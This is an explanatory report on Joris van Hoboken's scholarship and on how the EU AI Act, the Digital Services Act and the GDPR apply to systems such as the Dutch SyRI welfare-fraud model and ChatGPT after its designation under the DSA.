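# Joris van Hoboken on the EU AI Act and platform law

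## Van Hoboken's work and the three EU laws it concerns

Joris van Hoboken is professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam and founding director of the DSA Observatory, a research project on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's regulation on the duties and liability of online intermediaries. He has published since 2008 on search engines, data protection and platforms, and more recently on cloud computing and quantum technology. Much of this work deals with systems that rank information or score people, so it is relevant to the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. No title on his university publication list names that Act, so the evidence for his position is indirect and comes from studies he wrote with others, interviews, conference panels and reports that governments commissioned.

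### From mathematics to platform law

Van Hoboken took a degree in theoretical mathematics in 2002 and one in law in 2006, according to *Prof. J.V.J. van Hoboken*, his profile at Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR). He was co-director of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, in 2006 and sat on its board from 2007 to 2017, chairing it for part of that time. He advised the Dutch data protection authority in 2007 and 2008, and has since carried out studies for several Dutch ministries, the European Commission, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and UNESCO.

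Van Hoboken's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Search engine freedom*, examined what the right to freedom of expression implies for the law on web search engines, a question that has arisen again with chatbots. He was at New York University from 2013 to 2016 and then took up a part-time chair in Fundamental Rights and the Digital Transformation at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB).

Microsoft helped pay for that chair. According to VUB's *About the chair*, the university set it up in 2017 in cooperation with the company, and van Hoboken's term ended on 1 October 2022. Early in his term, he said in an interview, VUB's *Who will protect our fundamental liberties*, that the agreement with Microsoft explicitly guaranteed full academic freedom. This assurance is his own and appeared in a university publication, so it has limited value as independent evidence. He disclosed the funding in his academic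 work, including in a footnote to a 2021 article. The funding matters to readers of his platform work because Microsoft is one of the companies that the DSA regulates most heavily. The Commission placed its search engine Bing and its network LinkedIn in the strictest tier in April 2023, after he had left the chair.

Since 1 March 2024 he has held a full chair in information law in Amsterdam, "with special emphasis on Law and Digital Infrastructure". When IViR announced the appointment, it defined the subject as covering the law on communications, computation and online platforms, as well as how digital infrastructure shapes law and regulation. He also leads a research group on the law and governance of quantum technologies, which accounts for a good part of his recent output.

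The DSA Observatory began in January 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the DSA, and followed the negotiations closely. It publishes analysis and brings together academics, civil society and officials. Its stated approach is to treat fundamental rights and democratic values "as a means to confront platform power". The Dutch education ministry and several foundations, including the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator, have funded it.

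Van Hoboken founded the Observatory, but much of what it publishes is by other people, whose views are their own. Their contributions are where the AI Act is mentioned by name. In a recent post, Buse Çetin and Natalia Stanusch of the non-profit AI Forensics called for documentation under the AI Act to feed into risk assessments under the DSA. The DSA Observatory's *Learning Call (25 June)* (2026), an online discussion of generative AI, followed the post.

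### What he has put on record about AI

The University of Amsterdam lists van Hoboken's publications and talks into 2026. The title closest to AI law is "The Algorithmic Learning Deficit", a 2021 chapter with Svetlana Yakovleva on AI, data protection and trade. The older publication list at IViR has no titles that name the AI Act from June 2021 to July 2023, when the EU institutions were negotiating it. The ten most recent titles at IViR, which run to July 2026, do not mention the Act either. They concern the DSA, a minimum age for social media, cloud computing, quantum technology and election disinformation.

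An article can discuss a law at length without naming it in its title. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) examines a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, the sort of system the AI Act now covers, but does not mention the proposal for the Act. The article appeared in December 2021, eight months after the Commission published that proposal, and it discusses a European Parliament resolution on AI from January of the same year.

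Van Hoboken's talks and events show more about his interests than his positions. On 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, he took part in a workshop on human rights impact assessment for AI systems. That November he helped organise a lecture by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt entitled "How to regulate AI?". In May 2026 he moderated a panel on digital sovereignty at CPDP, the annual privacy conference in Brussels. The programme, CPDP's *From AI and Quantum to EuroStack and Digital Commons*, included a question about the EU's move from exporting norms to "simplification", the Commission's word for trimming its digital laws. Moderators put such questions to others, so the panel is little evidence of his own views.

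He has said more about one use of AI, the moderation of online content. In the early VUB interview he said he was "very sceptical" of platforms' hopes that AI would help them stop illegal content and hate speech. He argued that algorithms are less neutral than people like to believe. In his view, they work well enough for someone in the majority but badly for a "statistical outlier", so they systematically disadvantage certain groups.

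In the position paper *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020) advised legislators not to mandate automated moderation, because the state of the art was "neither reliable nor effective". They cited Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity". Researchers had found that its errors affected racial groups unequally, and its developers advised against using it for automated moderation.

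That half of the argument is dated because it rests on the tools of early 2020, when GPT-2 was a notable text generator, and a legislator today would have to test the claim again. Two other recommendations do not depend on how good the tools are. The first was that rules on how platforms rank content threaten free speech about as much as rules on removing it, and need comparable safeguards. The second was that debates about governing speech should cover simple forms of automation as well as AI. The second fits poorly with the AI Act, which applies only to what it defines as AI, though the paper came out more than a year before a draft of the Act appeared.

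### What each of the three laws regulates

The oldest of the three laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It applies to the processing of personal data "wholly or partly by automated means", as Appelman and colleagues put it, whatever the technology. Whoever decides why and how to process the data must have a legal ground for doing so, collect no more than the purpose requires and tell people about the processing. Article 22 also gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

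National data protection authorities enforce the regulation and can impose large fines. Van Hoboken welcomed the fines in the VUB interview but saw two weaknesses. The meaning of key terms was still unsettled, starting with what counts as personal data when there are so many ways to anonymize data. The authorities also could not enforce every provision, so much would depend on what they chose to pursue.

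The DSA regulates intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or spread what other people post. Its first main part keeps an older liability rule, under which a hosting service is not liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. The second part sets duties that depend on the type and size of the service. All hosts must let people report illegal content and must explain their decisions to restrict it. Online platforms must also handle complaints. The strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms their services cause to society, such as harms to elections or fundamental rights. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access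 to data.

The AI Act starts from a product. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its core to European product safety law, the body of rules that also governs machinery and toys. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops an AI system and places it on the market, and to a lesser degree on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. How strict they are depends on the use:

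- The Act bans a short list of practices outright, among them certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- High-risk AI systems may enter the market only under conditions. They include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, policing or deciding on welfare benefits. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. Some deployers, public bodies above all, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.
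- Certain other systems carry duties of openness. A chatbot's provider must see to it that people know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
- For everything else the Act relies largely on voluntary codes.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no single use, so it does not fit a scheme that sorts systems by use. Legislators added separate rules for these models late in the negotiations. Providers must document their models, pass information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The DSA also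 uses the term "systemic risk", but for risks from very large services rather than from models.

One product can fall under all three laws, and Article 2 of the AI Act covers part of how they fit together. Article 2(5) leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged, so a platform that hosts AI-generated posts is protected from liability on the same terms as before. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force, so a company that meets every requirement of the AI Act can still break data protection law. The text adopted in 2024 makes two exceptions to this, one of which lets developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias. Article 2 does not explain how a risk assessment under the DSA should relate to one under the AI Act. The AI Act also overlaps with other EU laws, and the European Parliament's *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* has separate tables for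 the GDPR, the DSA and seven other instruments.

The laws also differ in what they offer people who have been harmed. Under the GDPR, people can complain to an authority, take that authority to court if they are dissatisfied with its answer, and claim compensation from whoever broke the rules. The DSA also provides for compensation. Kaminski and Selbst write that the AI Act contains "no individual right of redress", although concern for fundamental rights supposedly prompted it. This is slightly overstated, since anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority, people may demand an explanation of some high-risk decisions, and Kaminski and Selbst themselves allow that national courts may hear claims based on some provisions. But the Act has no compensation clause, and its institutions are designed to supervise products rather than to hear from the people affected by them.

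### The June 2024 interview

Van Hoboken made his broadest statement on technology and law in an interview that the University of Amsterdam published in June 2024 to mark his new chair. He called information law a dynamic and interdisciplinary field whose relevance is easy to explain, and gave disinformation, privacy and the power of large technology companies as examples. Asked which democratic principles were under pressure, he named freedom of expression and participation in society, both of which now depend heavily on those companies. He added the principle that people should have a say in technology that radically changes their lives. He said that "societies themselves should be able to direct their digital future" and that Google, Microsoft and governments should not settle the matter among themselves.

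Van Hoboken's only remarks on AI in the interview came when the interviewer asked whether society had acted too late on online platforms. He replied that people sometimes say the same about AI, and that it is a good idea to think earlier about quantum technology. But he said people were already discussing AI's possible impact in the 1960s. In his view, lawyers and researchers often foresee the consequences, but what they know remains only knowledge until society, companies and politicians act on it.

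He was fairly positive about political will. He thought the EU had been on a new path since 2015 and cited the DSA and its companion law on competition, the Digital Markets Act, as a stronger counterforce to the big platforms, but he warned of "huge challenges" in enforcement. He also noted that states use law early on to preserve their own position, as when Western governments tighten export rules to keep China from leading in quantum technology. Much of the rest was about quantum sensors that might see through walls, quantum computers that might break the encryption behind WhatsApp and online banking, and who should have access to such machines.

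When the interviewer asked whether the law protects democratic interests well, van Hoboken said he feared that in practice "the law serves the interests of powerful parties particularly well". They can pay for lawyers and lobby for new rules, and they use law strategically, for example in choosing where to establish themselves or how to handle data in different countries. Ordinary people mostly meet lawyers when they have a problem. He said new technology rules are especially shaped by the companies they are supposed to regulate. Rights to privacy, free speech and participation exist in principle, but keeping them takes constant effort. He hoped to keep advising policymakers and to give digitalisation a firmer place in legal education, starting with a new bachelor's course.

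He gave no examples to support this, and the two halves of the interview are in some tension. If regulated companies have so much influence over new rules, it is not obvious why the DSA should be a counterforce to them. His emphasis on enforcement probably reconciles the two, since a compromised statute may still be very useful if someone applies it.

The AI Act would have been a good test of the complaint. It leaves much of its practical content to technical standards written by private organisations, and companies with staff to spare are well placed to influence those standards. Van Hoboken did not mention the Act in the interview, although the EU adopted it the same month the interview appeared. The questions were about platforms and quantum technology, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought of the Act.

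## The SyRI welfare-fraud system: fundamental rights and data protection

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. Van Hoboken's most detailed published discussion of a public body scoring people by computer is in an article about the ruling by Appelman and colleagues.

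### How SyRI selected people

Dutch agencies were linking files well before SyRI had its own legal basis. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. From 2014, a statute let municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service and other bodies form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for them. The English text of The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 categories of data that the system could process, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, past fines, civic integration duties and whether someone had health insurance.

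An agency merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran a risk model on the result. The model gave points for each risk indicator it found, and more points for improbable ones. Anyone who scored above a preset threshold became a potential hit. The agency then restored the names and passed the hits to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who removed errors and decided who was worth investigating. Those people became the subject of a "risk report", which stayed in a register for up to two years and which the police and prosecutors could also request.

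The government never disclosed which indicators it used. Parliamentary papers gave a few examples, such as a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, or two benefit claimants living together but registered at different addresses. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, but nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a report on them existed. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. According to Dutch press reports that Appelman and colleagues cite, the system had not uncovered a single case of fraud.

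### The judgment of February 2020

A coalition of civil rights groups brought the case, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a proper basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". An interference is necessary only if it is proportionate and there is no less intrusive alternative.

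The Hague District Court ruled against the state but accepted several of its arguments. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It rejected the argument that the state had to show in advance that SyRI worked. It also thought that using the system only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

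The legislation failed because its safeguards were inadequate. The state told the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" but kept the indicators and the model secret, so the judges could not check this. They also could not tell whether the state had dealt with the risk of bias against poorer people or immigrants. The court could think of hardly any personal data that the legislation kept out of SyRI. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined use of the data beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

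The court interpreted Article 8 using three GDPR principles: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which they were collected) and data minimisation (using no more than necessary). It did not rule on whether SyRI broke any specific GDPR article. It declared the SyRI provisions non-binding in their current form, which left the state free to try again with better safeguards, and it refused to order disclosure of the risk models. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that, after the ruling, the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems and many municipal councils questioned local ones.

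### What Appelman and colleagues credit and criticise

Appelman and colleagues call the court's focus on safeguards "entirely justified" and treat it as beyond dispute that this degree of secrecy fails the Article 8 test. They also approve of the court's attention to where the state used SyRI as well as how it worked. They emphasize a phrase the court took from Strasbourg case law, that governments bear a "special responsibility" when they apply new technology, and read it as holding the state to a higher standard.

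Their first criticism is technical. The Convention is a Council of Europe treaty, while the GDPR is EU law. EU law must protect private life at least as well as the Convention does, but that does not mean the Convention contains everything the EU has added. The court could have applied the GDPR directly, alongside Article 8. Appelman and colleagues suspect the court relied on Article 8 because it was easier. Dutch judges may not test statutes against the Dutch constitution, so litigants are used to invoking the Convention, and its looser wording let the court avoid a detailed GDPR analysis.

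They also object that the court did not address whether the SyRI statute was clear and foreseeable enough to be a proper legal basis. In their view, this gave the secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that enough safeguards could fix. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, give this point more weight and expect digital welfare schemes to "fall short of meeting basic requirements of legality".

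They consider it crucial that the court discussed bias at all, but criticise it for treating bias as a transparency problem under Article 8 rather than under Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. They think this makes discrimination look like a fault that engineers can fix, when it is a political and social matter. In fairness to the court, the claimants had not invoked Article 14, and judges who cannot see the indicators have little to assess besides the lack of transparency.

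More generally, Appelman and colleagues see transparency mostly as a precondition for answering the main question, whether the effect of fraud suspicion on people's lives is justified. In their view, debates about what counts as profiling or machine learning can distract from that question. They want lawyers to start from the technology and question the policy choices behind it. They admit that human rights review is a weak tool for this, since courts rarely examine closely whether the aim is legitimate.

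Appelman and colleagues doubt that data protection law does better. A national statute with suitable safeguards can authorise automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR otherwise restricts, and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring as an acceptable purpose. Soon after the judgment, the Dutch government proposed a broader law on data sharing, which critics called "Super SyRI". The proposal initially covered areas such as money laundering and organised crime, and ministers could add others, including welfare, by decree. Appelman and colleagues thought such a framework law was hard to reconcile with the state's special responsibility, because parliament would never debate the individual systems.

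### SyRI under the AI Act

The following application of the AI Act to SyRI is this report's own, not van Hoboken's, and is based on the text adopted in 2024. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, so the question is what those duties would require once they apply.

The AI Act might not cover SyRI at all. Article 3 covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. SyRI would probably not count as AI if officials had set every indicator and score by hand, as the phrase "simple decision tree" suggests, but it would if the model had learned its scores from past cases. Someone flagged by mistake would suffer the same harm in both cases. The Hague District Court accepted that the state was not using deep learning at the time,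 but noted that the legislation allowed it.

If SyRI counted as AI, it would very likely be high-risk, at least for welfare, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tools, but never those that profile people, and both sides in the SyRI case agreed that SyRI did. The ministry could therefore probably not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that a risk report only starts an investigation.

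A ministry that had the model built and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. As provider, it would have the usual duties for high-risk AI systems, including examining its data for bias and keeping logs. It would carry out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act does not require an outside body to assess welfare systems. As deployer, it would have to assign competent people to oversee the system, register its use in an EU database and inform people that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The duty to inform people would have ended much of the secrecy towards residents, if choosing whom to investigate counts as a decision.

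Before first use, the ministry would also owe a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It must contain:

- a description of the process in which the authority will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

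The authority sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and a summary goes into the EU database.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, which must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The Dutch state had carried out one such assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied, and argued that individual projects did not need their own. The Hague District Court was not persuaded, but it did not base its ruling on this point.

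Article 22 is the other addition. The court held that a risk report significantly affects the person concerned but did not decide whether the decision to issue one was fully automated. The claimants had argued that analysts are not meaningfully involved if they only delete false positives. That argument has been stronger since December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. A statute could still authorise SyRI under the exception for national law, so Article 22 would mainly improve the safeguards.

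### Does Article 27 require a justification?

The court had to decide whether the fight against fraud justified this intrusion into private life. The Article 27 list does not require an authority to answer that question. The ministry could complete the assessment by describing its procedure, naming the districts, listing false suspicion and stigma as risks, appointing overseers and opening a complaints desk, without explaining why it needed to link 17 kinds of data. This follows from the Act's origin in product safety law, which generally assumes that a product has a legitimate use and sets conditions for selling it.

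The Act's bans are an exception because they rule out some uses altogether. A claimant could argue that SyRI was prohibited social scoring because it drew on data from so many parts of people's lives, but would still have to show that the resulting treatment was disproportionate or took place in a context unrelated to the data. Either point would be contested for a check on benefit claims.

Supporters of rights assessments think this understates their value. In a legal opinion on the draft Act, AWO (2023), a consultancy and law firm for data rights, argued that the assessments would add meaningfully to existing protection. The draft's rules on reporting and market surveillance applied only after a risk had materialised, so deployers needed to plan ahead to keep risks to rights at a "socially acceptable (low) level". Deployers could resolve any overlap with the GDPR by doing both assessments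 together. On this view, the necessity test comes in through Article 35 of the GDPR. One could add that an authority can hardly describe a risk to a fundamental right without considering whether the interference is justified, because a justified interference does not violate the right.

This answer is good as long as both assessments are honest. But the European Parliament's version of June 2023 barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a plan to mitigate its risks, and Article 27 of the adopted Act has no such rule. The body that wants the system also writes the assessment, and the court objected to much the same arrangement in SyRI's steering group. Under the AI Act, the judges would have had far better evidence than they had in 2020, but they would still have needed Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights to decide the case.

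### Advice to Amsterdam on private sensors

Van Hoboken and seven co-authors went further than Article 27 on this point in a study commissioned by the city of Amsterdam on cameras, wifi trackers, smart billboards and other sensors that companies place in public space. *Gemeentelijke grip op private sensorgegevens* (Janssen, Verboeket et al., 2022) suggested that when the city wants to obtain data from these sensors, it could supplement the GDPR assessment with IAMA, a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. IAMA covers all fundamental rights and takes officials through necessity, proportionality and less intrusive alternatives while a plan is still being designed. Using it would be voluntary.

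In the rest of the advice, Janssen and colleagues were cautious about what a city can do. Amsterdam already required companies to report their sensors to a public register, but they expected this to bring only limited improvement, because it depends on residents using their rights. They suggested subsidising organisations that file data requests collectively. They also advised that data sharing affecting fundamental rights needs a specific basis in statute.

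### Trade rules as a limit on AI regulation

Trade agreements can limit which AI rules a government may adopt. Yakovleva and van Hoboken start with data flows in *The Algorithmic Learning Deficit*. Agreements on the American model, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, require each party to let businesses transfer data across borders. A government may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective, but only if it does not discriminate arbitrarily and the restrictions go no further than necessary. Under World Trade Organization case law, "necessary" means that no reasonably available alternative would achieve the same protection with less harm to trade, which governments have rarely found easy to show.

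The EU's model clauses of 2018 contain a much wider exception, but only for privacy and personal data. A party may adopt whatever safeguards "it deems appropriate" to protect them. Other interests, such as safety or cybersecurity, are covered by narrower exceptions or have none of their own. Yakovleva and van Hoboken saw a perverse incentive for governments to present restrictions on data flows as privacy protection when they want them for another reason. In their view, this could push EU regulation of AI "deeper into the realm of data protection" and away from a separate framework.

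They considered data protection too narrow for that role. It applies only to personal data, and a trained model may no longer contain any. It also gives rights to individuals and does little to address effects on whole groups or the question of who profits from what companies learn from data. They cited earlier work by van Hoboken and the computer scientist Seda Gürses, who had suggested consumer protection, software regulation or treating some services as utilities. The EU has since adopted a separate framework in the AI Act, so the fear that it would regulate AI mainly through the GDPR has not come true. The argument about trade exceptions still matters, because an AI Act rule that restricts data flows could not automatically rely on an exception for privacy.

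The same governments that want data to flow freely have proposed or signed clauses that forbid states to demand access to a company's source code. Yakovleva and van Hoboken argue that these clauses protect the more valuable asset, because the learning is in the algorithms and the companies that own them are concentrated in the United States and China. They do not work out what the clauses mean for supervising AI. One likely conflict is with Article 74 of the AI Act, which lets authorities inspect the source code of a high-risk AI system when documents and tests have proved insufficient. The US agreement with Mexico and Canada allows regulators to demand code for a specific investigation, so similar wording would probably allow an Article 74 inspection. A general duty to hand over code before a product goes on sale would be much harder to defend.

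## ChatGPT and election disinformation: where the AI Act meets the DSA

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. All three had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks that ChatGPT and its algorithms pose, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being.

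ChatGPT runs on general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act regulates separately, so OpenAI now has to manage "systemic risk" under both the AI Act and the DSA, which define it differently. Van Hoboken's work is relevant mainly to the DSA, through an early thesis on search engines, a study of hosting services and recent joint research on elections.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Under Article 3(j) of the DSA, a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to query, in principle, the whole web and it returns results in any format. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that they argued for classifying ChatGPT this way in 2023, when it was about to gain access to the web. They add that since 2024, both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules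 for search engines.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the new duties fall on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Search Engine Journal reads the decision as covering "ChatGPT itself", and the Commission's notice names the product without limiting the designation to any one function. The difference matters when the model answers from its training without searching the web.

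Van Hoboken's 2012 thesis on search engines helps explain why the classification is plausible. It compared search engines with the press, internet access providers and libraries. A search engine selects and ranks what others have published, so its choices affect the company itself, publishers who want an audience and users who want information. A chatbot with search also selects, but it then writes a single answer, and many users will never open the pages behind it. This makes the thesis's concern with selection more pressing but weakens the comparison with a library.

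The designation leaves open who is liable for a wrong answer. The DSA protects a hosting service from liability for information that its users provide, but ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that users provided them. *Hosting intermediary services and illegal content online*, a 2018 study for the Commission by van Hoboken, João Pedro Quintais and others, examined which services the older version of this rule covered. It sorted services by function, including search, and found that the case law's distinction between neutral and active services left the position of many newer services uncertain. The DSA kept the basic rule and still leaves the status of search engines to case-by-case assessment.

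### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA starts from a service with many users, while the AI Act starts from a model with advanced capabilities.

| | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Very large platforms and search engines | The most capable general-purpose AI models |
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU, then designation | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision |
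| Systemic risk | The spread of illegal content, or harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public security, health or minors, arising from the service or its use | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread through products built on the model |
| Main duties | Assess risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
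| Openness | The provider publishes its risk assessment and audit reports, with confidential parts removed | The provider gives technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request |
| Maximum fine | 6% of annual worldwide turnover | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble connects the Act to the DSA. When a provider builds a model into a designated platform or search engine, the model comes under the DSA's risk-management rules. The AI Act's corresponding duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The aim is to spare companies from doing the same assessment twice.

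The presumption covers only duties that have a counterpart in the DSA, so it does not excuse OpenAI from documenting its models or protecting them from theft. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT covers little of what those customers build. The presumption also appears in a recital, which cannot override a binding article. If OpenAI did none of the testing that Article 55 requires and pointed to its DSA report instead, the Commission would have good grounds to object.

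Even so, the presumption could let a weaker assessment replace a stronger one. The DSA requires a provider to consider how its algorithms contribute to risk but does not prescribe adversarial testing of the underlying model. The recital's effect will depend on how strictly the Commission, which supervises both sets of duties, reads the word "corresponding".

### What the election studies found

The DSA names risks to elections but uses the word "disinformation" only in its preamble. In *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act*, an article that IViR lists for 2025, van Hoboken, Doris Buijs and Ronan Fahy (who also publishes as Ronan Ó Fathaigh) analyse how the DSA applies to disinformation. They then assess whether the Commission's actions are compatible with the right to freedom of expression.

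Fahy, Toepoel and van Hoboken (2025) go through the rules in more detail in *European regulatory frameworks on election disinformation applicable to community-governed platforms*, a report from January of that year. They ask which rules apply to platforms whose users do most of the moderation, with Wikipedia as the main case. They survey EU legislation, Commission guidance, national laws and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Their central conclusion is that the DSA does not require platforms to remove election disinformation.

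The DSA can still lead to the removal of false information where a member state has made it illegal. Fahy and colleagues cite research that found applicable laws in 11 member states. In Cyprus, for example, spreading false news can carry a two-year prison sentence. Content that breaks such a law is "illegal content" under the DSA, so national authorities can use the DSA's procedure for removal orders, and anyone can report the content to the platform.

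Very large services must also reduce systemic risks. On a strict reading, disinformation can contribute to a systemic risk, above all through its effects on elections, but is not one in itself. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines suggest measures such as directing users to official information and making false content less prominent. A provider that chooses other measures must prove to the Commission that they are equally effective.

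The strongest pressure to remove content comes from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. Its signatories commit to policies against harmful false information, which can include prohibiting it. TikTok reported removing more than 250,000 videos in the EU in the run-up to the 2024 European elections. Fahy and colleagues consider this crucial because the code has become part of how the DSA works in practice. Much of what platforms remove under the code may be lawful speech.

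Human rights case law is hard to reconcile with broad removal. In a case about a Ukrainian election law, the Strasbourg court held that the Convention does not forbid people to discuss information they strongly suspect is untrue. It also ruled unanimously against Poland in three cases about a procedure requiring judges to decide within 24 hours whether a campaign statement was false. These cases concerned courts and prosecutors rather than platforms' own rules, but the Commission has accepted that measures under the DSA must respect Strasbourg case law.

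*Critical legal analysis of the application of European election disinformation regulation* (Fahy, Trogrlić and van Hoboken, October 2025) applies these rules to Wikipedia. It draws on an earlier account of Wikipedia's internal measures, *Policies and risk-mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (Fahy, Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025). Wikipedia does not allow users' own opinions or unsourced claims, and it keeps a public record of edits and disputes. Its DSA auditors examined only what the Wikimedia Foundation does, not the volunteers who do most of the moderation. As of October 2025, the Commission had taken regulatory action under the DSA against every very large platform except Wikipedia.

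In the October report, Fahy and colleagues do not treat community moderation as a complete solution. A group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and broke its rules to promote their ideology. Fahy and colleagues also find that Wikipedia is not strictly obliged to join the disinformation code, which became an official DSA code of conduct in 2025. However, a very large platform that refuses an invitation to join without properly explaining why risks having the refusal count against it.

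These findings raise doubts about designating services by size alone, which puts Wikipedia and TikTok in the same tier although they work very differently. The project behind the reports later recommended a "more risk-sensitive designation model" and asked the Commission to consider an exception for encyclopaedias, according to Planet Wikimedia's *How the Wikipedia model can help improve platform regulation* (2026). Wikimedia would benefit from such a change. The summary attributes the recommendations to unnamed researchers in Amsterdam and at the Catalan research centre Eurecat, so they may not be van Hoboken's.

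Neither the January nor the October report mentions the AI Act. Their closest reference is to a measure in the election guidelines under which services should "significantly decrease" the reach of AI-generated election disinformation. The measure presupposes content that circulates publicly. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, so until someone posts it elsewhere, volunteers can't correct it and services have no reach to reduce.

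### A false polling date

Suppose that a week before an election, ChatGPT searches the web, misreads an old page and gives voters the wrong polling day, Monday instead of Sunday. One voter believes the answer and posts it on a large social network. The analysis below applies the AI Act and the DSA to this case. It is not van Hoboken's, although it relies on the election reports for parts of the DSA.

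The AI Act's duties for the model would probably contribute little. OpenAI must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, and assess systemic risks. But the Act's definition covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which excludes getting a date wrong, since weaker models do so more often. The code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but this means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, not an unintended error. The wrong date would also hardly count as a serious incident, because it causes no physical harm and does not clearly breach a law protecting fundamental rights.

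ChatGPT is also not a high-risk AI system in this case. Annex III includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, and a general assistant has no such purpose. Article 50 requires OpenAI to make clear that users are dealing with a machine and to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, but a correctly labelled answer can still give the wrong date. In its Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to delay the marking duty for older systems.

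The DSA fits the problem better because Article 34 covers actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections, whether or not anyone intended them. Wrong voting information from a service with well over 100 million users is easy to foresee. By contrast, the Commission's usual definition of disinformation requires an intention to deceive or to gain something, as Fahy and colleagues explain in the January report, and a software error involves no such intention.

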